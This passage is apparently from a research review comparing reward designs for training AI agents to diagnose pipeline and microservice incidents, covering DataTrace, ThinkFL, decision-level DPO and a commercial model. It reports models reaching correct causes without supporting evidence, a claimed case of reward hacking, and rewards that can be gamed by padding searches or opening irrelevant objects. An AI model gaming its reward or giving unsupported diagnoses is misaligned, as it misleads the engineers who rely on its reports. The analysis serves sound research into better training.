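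The imitation result is less reliable. In the same table, unsupported correct answers make up 20.0% of all that model's attempts, which is impossible if only 17.1% were correct. In a separate test with about 180 attempts per model, imitation raised accuracy from 22.8% to 34.1% and the unsupported share from 9.8% to 39.3%. The two tests give conflicting results on accuracy, but imitation produced more unsupported answers in both. Kwok and colleagues suggest that short, confident examples teach the model to answer decisively without teaching it to investigate.

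They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Both answers in a pair named the same correct cause, but only the better one followed the path. The unsupported share was about the same after DPO as after imitation.

An appendix has the most informative comparison for partial credit. On renamed-column faults, 62.2% of the untrained model's correct answers were unsupported. Training with credit for evidence reduced that to 20.8%, and training that rewarded only the correct cause reduced it to 29.2%, about four-fifths of the same improvement. This is probably because agents that inspect the path are right more often, so rewarding correct answers also reinforces inspecting it. The researchers tested this on only one kind of fault, the one with the most tempting shortcut.

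The habit transferred only partly to other pipelines. On renamed columns in a retail pipeline that the model hadn't trained on, the unsupported share of correct answers fell from 71.9% to 37.5%. In a warehouse pipeline, it fell only from 76.5% to 60.8%. A different model, Qwen2.5-14B, almost never inspected the path on these faults, so GRPO had little to reinforce, and two rounds of it left the model's unsupported share nearly unchanged (27.6% before, 26.3% after).

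### The fixed test and the later rounds

The gains almost vanish on the fixed test, where each model attempts 64 tasks twice, and the small changes that remain could easily be luck. Qwen3-30B got five attempts right both before and after training, while its grounded answers rose from two to four. Qwen3.6-27B, a stronger model, went from 75 correct answers to 77 and from 65 grounded answers to 67.

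These two models were trained in a different loop, in which the program that generates tasks continually searches for the solver's current weaknesses. The loop's reward isn't gated, so an agent earns coverage points whatever cause it names. The weak results on the fixed test therefore neither support the matched batch's results nor count as a failed replication of them.

The loop was also unstable. These are averages over three runs with Qwen3-30B:

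| Round | Correct cause | Share of correct answers that were unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (untrained) | 89.6% | 50.7% |
| 2 | 97.2% | 18.5% |
| 3 | 98.6% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 97.9% | 34.7% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 30.2% |
| 6 | 99.3% | 32.8% |

Stopping after round 2 would have meant reporting a drop of 32 points, compared with 2.5 points after round 3.

These results don't establish that the gated reward works better than the ungated one, because the choice of tasks could explain any difference between them. The untrained Qwen3-30B was right 3.9% of the time on the fixed test, 29.2% on the matched batch and 89.6% on the loop's first tasks.

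### Problems with a single accepted path

Kwok and colleagues accept one evidence path per task, although an agent can often reach the cause by another. They checked how much of the accepted path an agent would cover by taking a shortest route from a symptom to the cause. In seven of the 64 tasks, at least one such route covered less than half, so an agent that took it and got the right answer might not be counted as grounded. Four of those seven tasks had only one shortest route, but the accepted path also included evidence from other symptoms.

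The payments incident would have the same problem. An engineer could find the cause by reading the day's configuration pushes and then confirming that requests were waiting for connections. If the accepted path also included checkout and its timeouts, this sensible investigation would cover only part of that path. Rewarding coverage in training would push a model toward the accepted path even when another was quicker.

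Coverage also doesn't show that an agent used what it opened. In a pilot, the researchers reran 55 tasks and hid the contents of each object on the path as the agent opened it. Of 17 diagnoses that had been correct and grounded, only two changed. The agents may have found the same information elsewhere, but the result gives little reason to think the path determined their answers.

A model could also raise its coverage by opening as many objects as time allows, because the gated reward doesn't penalize irrelevant ones. The researchers' precision score would expose this, but they don't report it for the matched batch. They also designed an audit in which experts would judge whether the evidence was sufficient. So far they have tried it only with simulated raters, so nobody knows whether engineers would agree with the grounded label.

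### Rewarding the rank of the cause

In *ThinkFL*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained small models on microservice failures, which are closer to the payments incident. The model starts from one slow or failed request. It can look up which services that request called next or which measurements were abnormal, and it finishes with a ranked list of suspected causes.

The first reward depended only on the rank of the true cause: 1 for first place, 0.5 for second, 0.33 for third and so on. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters stayed at an average reward of about 0.38 throughout training. An 8-billion-parameter model got worse, and its answers got shorter.

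Zhang and colleagues call the larger model's decline reward hacking, which seems like the wrong term, since a model that exploits a reward ought to earn more of it. They attribute both failures to the steep drop in reward between ranks, which leaves most answers with almost none. That may be part of it, but the smaller model averaged 0.38, so it was often earning something. The reward already gave partial credit in the form of half marks for a near miss, but it gave none for the investigation.

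The replacement adds two other considerations:

score = R + 0.2P − 0.2H

R, the new rank score, is 1 for first place, 0.9 for second and 0.8 for third. P scores the route the model took, and H is a penalty for listing a suspect twice or listing one the model never came across in its investigation.

If the investigation reached the true cause, the route score P is higher the closer to the end that happened. If it never reached the cause, P is the number of steps divided by ten, up to a maximum of 1. A ten-step search that misses the cause therefore gets the same route score as any search that ends on it, and when every answer in a group is wrong, the longest search tends to score best. Zhang and colleagues chose this rule because a longer search might still turn up useful evidence. Unlike the gated reward in DataTrace, it lets the model learn from incidents it gets wrong, but the model can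 also learn to keep searching unnecessarily.

Training then had three stages. The model first imitated 100 example conversations and practiced calling the tools in the right format. It then earned points for trying new routes, and it trained on the full score only in the last stage. Its mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the rank of the true cause) rose from 0.485 after the first stage to 0.544 after the second and 0.629 after the third. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024, averaged about 0.53 with the same tools. A Qwen model of the same small size also improved at every stage.

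The full recipe clearly beat the rank-only reward, but this comparison can't show which part of the score helped, because the stages also changed the training data and gave the model more practice.

The shape of a reward can affect what a model learns. On one of the six test sets, the last stage reduced the share of incidents with the true cause ranked first from 61.1% to 49.3%, but raised the share with it in the top three from 63.8% to 86.7%. One would expect this from a rule that gives second place 0.9. The change would help an engineer who reads the whole list, but not one who reverts the first suspected change, who would be worse off. This was not the general pattern, since both shares rose on four of the other sets.

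### Training on single decisions

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis via Small Language Models*, retested an 8-billion-parameter version of ThinkFL on four datasets. The model never gave the type of fault or the time, although the prompt asked for both, so none of its answers was complete. It was also poor at naming components. Its training had rewarded only the location of the fault.

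Their own work starts from 640 attempts by Qwen3-4B to diagnose incidents from OpenRCA's bank dataset. In 68% of them, the final answer departed from the model's own analysis of how the failure had spread. In 76%, the model cited a large anomaly score as the reason for its choice. A report like this could earn P1 and P2 for its analysis even though its final answer names a different cause.

Lee and colleagues train only the model's decision, not the analysis that leads to it. They cut the model's reasoning off at 30%, 45% or 60% of its length and generate 16 endings from each cut. If some endings give the right component and others the wrong one, they pair a right ending with a wrong one and train on the pair with DPO. They do the same for the fault type and the time. The training affects only the text after the cut, so it doesn't reinforce or discourage the shared analysis. If all 16 endings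 are wrong, they give the model hints until it produces a right one, then remove the hints before training.

In one incident, a fault in a machine slowed several services, and a service called frontend logged two errors. The untrained model mentioned the machine in seven of its eight answers but named it as the cause in only one. After training, it named the machine as the cause in all eight. Seven of the untrained model's answers would therefore have passed a rubric item for mentioning the machine, but only one would have passed an item for identifying it as the cause.

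A third set of pairs uses partial credit. An answer gets 1 point for the right component, 1 for the right fault type and 1 for a time within 60 seconds, or half a point for a time within five minutes. The researchers pair high-scoring endings with low-scoring ones, but both endings in a pair must be right, or both wrong, on the element that the training is meant to correct. This limits how much getting one element right can make up for getting another wrong. For example, if two answers agree on the fault type, but one has the right time and the wrong component while the other has the right component and the wrong time, their scores tie and they don't form a pair.

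The full system answered 48.7% of the bank incidents completely, compared with 18.5% for a fine-tuned system more than three times its size. Much of that result came from a better prompt, which includes how often each signal looks abnormal on an ordinary day. Adding the partial-credit pairs raised the figure only from 47.1% to 48.7%, a difference of less than one of the 56 test incidents. Averaged across the datasets, the pairs raised accuracy on all three elements, but component accuracy fell by 1.5 points on the bank data and fault-type accuracy fell by 3.9 points on another dataset.

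This is the closest thing to a direct test of partial credit in incident diagnosis, but it has two weaknesses. Each step added both a new kind of training pair and more pairs overall, so part of any gain could come from the extra data. The test also awards points for the parts of a short answer but none for a causal link.

### A commercial model with an unknown reward

ResolveAI, which sells AI agents for on-call work, announced SRE-1 on November 19, 2026. It is a 27-billion-parameter model built on open weights and trained by reinforcement learning alone. The company tested it on 49 difficult production incidents, with five attempts at each. Training raised the share of attempts that passed from 6.9% to 38.8%. During training, the tools returned only data that had been available when the alert fired, so the model couldn't find the answer in later records.

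This is the largest gain in this section and the only one on live production incidents. But the release doesn't describe the reward or specify whether the 49 incidents were separate from the training data.

The low starting success rate doesn't by itself mean that the company needed partial credit, and a pass-or-fail reward could have been enough. If every incident had a 6.9% chance of success and each group contained 16 attempts, about 68% of the groups would contain at least one success to learn from. Real incidents vary in difficulty, so the true share would be lower.

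### Comparisons still to run

| Reward or training score | Credit if the named cause is wrong | Credit for the path |
|---|---|---|
| DataTrace, matched batch | None | Share of the path inspected, if the cause is right |
| DataTrace, six-round loop | Yes, for coverage | Share of the path inspected |
| ThinkFL | Yes, for a near miss or a long search | Up to 0.2 points |
| Lee and colleagues' partial-credit pairs | Yes, for the fault type and time | None |
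| SRE-1 | Not described in the release | Not described in the release |

Together, these runs are good evidence for reinforcement learning on diagnosis but only weak evidence for partial credit. In the comparisons that came closest to isolating partial credit, it added 8.4 points in better-supported answers on renamed columns and 1.6 points in complete answers on the bank data.

None of the rewards described here can show how to weight the links in a causal chain, because none has a separate item for each link. DataTrace counts every object on the path equally. It would be useful to train two copies of the same model on the same incidents, one with most of the weight on T and the other with most of it on P1 and P2, and have engineers compare the reports.

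The effect of order would be the easiest to test, because Kwok and colleagues already have a gated reward and an ungated one and could train one model with each on the matched batch. Training a third model with a reward for the correct cause alone would show how much the path credit contributes on faults other than renamed columns. None of these studies tested gates that run backward from the symptom.

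The researchers' rewards also contain no item for detection gaps. Such an item would be harder to test, but DataTrace offers a way to get the labels. In one of its faults, the testers remove the check that keeps order numbers unique, and a duplicate order then inflates the totals without any test failing. The missing check is labeled as the root cause, and the testers know it is missing because they removed it. In a small trial, GPT-4o mini inspected this check in all 30 attempts and found that it wasn't enforced, but never identified it as the cause.

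A tester could treat alerts the same way by running the payments incident twice, once with an alert on connection wait time and once without. D would apply only to the version without the alert. In the other version, the report would earn the same two points for not claiming that an alert was missing.

The mix of the two versions would affect what the model learns. Detection failed in about 36% of the Microsoft Teams incidents and did not fail in 52%. With that mix, a model that always reported a monitoring gap would average 0.72 points per incident, and one that never did would average 1.04, so a model that couldn't tell the difference would learn never to report a gap. With equal numbers of each version, both habits would average the same score, and the model could improve only by checking which alerts existed.
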